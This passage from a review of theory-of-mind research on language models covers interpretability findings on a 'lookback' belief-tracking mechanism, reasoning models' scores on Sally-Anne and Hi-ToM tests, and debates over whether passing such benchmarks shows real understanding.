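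Prakash and colleagues found a mechanism that they call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom ticket. One half of the ticket stays on the coat and the owner keeps the other, so that matching the halves later retrieves the coat. In the model, the tickets are internal labels for order, such as "second character" or "first drink". The model answers the question about Carla in two steps:

1. While reading, it attaches the labels "second character" and "second object" to the word "coffee", along with the label "second drink". The question about Carla and the cup produces the same character and object labels, and attention uses the match to retrieve "second drink".
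2. A further match uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

MemN2N's hops also used the result of one lookup to guide the next, but nobody designed these two steps into the language model.

To test the explanation, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B on pairs of stories and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. In the second story of a pair, Carla appears first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the vector at the end of this story's question about Carla to the same point in the original story.

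When they copied the vector from a layer after layer 56, the answer to the original story changed from "coffee" to "tea", because by then the vector contained the drink itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The explanation predicts this, because at that stage the vector contained only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

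The researchers also added sentences stating whether one character could see the other's actions. Replacing the model's internal representation of "cannot observe" with that of "can observe" changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Llama therefore used the sentence about visibility to answer what the character knew. Prakash and colleagues call this step a visibility lookback, but because the stories had only two characters, they could not determine exactly what information it retrieves.

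This is good evidence that the model was not just matching surface patterns in these stories. But the stories leave out much of what makes the Sally-Anne test difficult. They have two characters and two objects, and the text states who can see whom. Each container is filled only once, so nobody holds a belief that used to be true, as Sally does. Bob's ignorance about the cup is not a false belief. The researchers also used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly, so the results describe only how it succeeds. However, they also found the mechanism in BigToM's more natural stories and in two other models.

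Prakash and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who found that a simple linear formula could be used to read different characters' beliefs from a model's internal vectors. Changing those vectors substantially changed the model's scores on theory-of-mind questions, so the information affected its answers.

### Reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for such models on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories. It attributes the improvement to greater robustness, meaning that changes to a story cause fewer errors, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. The researchers had also planned to test the models on ToMi-type datasets, but judged the expense and environmental impact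 too high.

Dhole (2026), in *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, likewise considers most classic tests for children trivial for leading models when presented as text. Dhole adds that books and websites discuss the Sally-Anne test at length, so models may pass a standard version partly because it is familiar.

Hi-ToM extended ToMi's format in 2023 and is harder. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, each story comes with five questions, from where an object is (order 0) to fourth-order beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Bob thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks it is. Characters also talk to each other and sometimes lie. There are 15 possible answers, so random guessing would be correct less than 7 per cent of the time.

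The number of belief records rises quickly with the order. For $n$ characters, and counting only chains in which nobody appears twice in a row, order $k$ requires

$$n(n-1)^{k-1}$$

records for each object. With five characters, that is 5 records at order one, 20 at order two and 320 at order four. A model that waits for the question needs only one of them, but has to get every step of the chain right.

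*Mind the Perspective* (2026) tested recent models on 400 Hi-ToM questions, divided evenly among the five orders. Its method, RecToM, has the model construct one character's perspective inside another's. The table compares RecToM with the best rival method for each model. The rival scores are calculated from the reported gains.

| Model | Best rival method | RecToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.25 | 100 |
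| Qwen3.5 | 93.75 | 100 |
| Gemini-3 | 89.25 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-4 | 83.75 | 99.5 |

RecToM's accuracy was at least 97.5 per cent at every order, so deeper nesting was no longer much of an obstacle. But the method guides the model's approach to the problem, so the rivals' scores better show how the models performed without that particular help. Even those scores are far above the 30 per cent that Llama 3.1 8B scored before its training on ExploreToM.

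Tests in other formats have given more mixed results. *OmniToM* (2026) had models list and label everyone's beliefs in 895 short stories, and found that they often recovered the facts but had trouble determining what each character knew. In ExploreToM (2024), models made more errors on shared facts than on what individual characters knew. The two used different stories, questions and models, so neither result refutes the other. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would give someone a particular belief. GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than human participants, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points lower.

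### The dispute over what the tests measure

As models pass more of these tests, researchers have shifted from debating whether models pass to debating what passing shows. Hu and colleagues describe several ways a correct answer can mislead.

A model can use background knowledge to answer a false-belief question correctly. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually kept there. ToMi partly guards against this by choosing objects and containers at random, but the story about the apple and the pantry shows that random choices create other problems.

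A developer may also train its model on failures that researchers have published, so that the score improves but the underlying method stays the same. Hu and colleagues call this problem "training away". New test stories do not fully solve it if the developer can keep updating the model with questions that users send in. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models that no longer change.

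In 2023, Ullman declined to publish a generator of altered stories, worried that a model could be trained on enough of its output to cover most of the possible cases. ExploreToM is such a generator, and Sclar and colleagues used it for training. They see its ability to produce new, difficult stories for any model as protection against leaked test data. Both views seem right, because new stories prevent a model from reciting answers, but it can still benefit from practice on similar stories, as with BABILong.

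Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, object to question-and-answer tests altogether. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is acting well in response. A test for people only needs to ask for a prediction, because people who can predict someone's behaviour can normally be assumed to use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for language models.

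The main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 97 per cent of the time but played hardly better than random. A later reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly but predicted only 64 per cent of the moves correctly. Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee good play, or vice versa.

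Hu and colleagues' concern about extra demands also applies to this test. The models had to use a long record of previous rounds, and Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to that. Llama 3 70B made mistakes even when the prompt stated the opponent's next move, so it had no mental state to infer. Those mistakes were failures to act on information, so they do not show that the model would misjudge where Sally will look.

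The two groups also disagree about whether it matters how a model reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues think a model that reaches human answers by a different route may not have theory of mind in the sense they care about, so winning at rock, paper, scissors would not settle the question for them. Riemer and colleagues think it does not matter in practice whether a model contains an explicit theory of other minds, as long as it adapts to them. They would therefore not consider evidence of lookbacks inside Llama decisive.

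Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction alone is enough for some uses, such as when a person asks a model for insight but makes the decision themselves. A false-belief question is a fair test for that purpose if the model cannot answer it by a shortcut.
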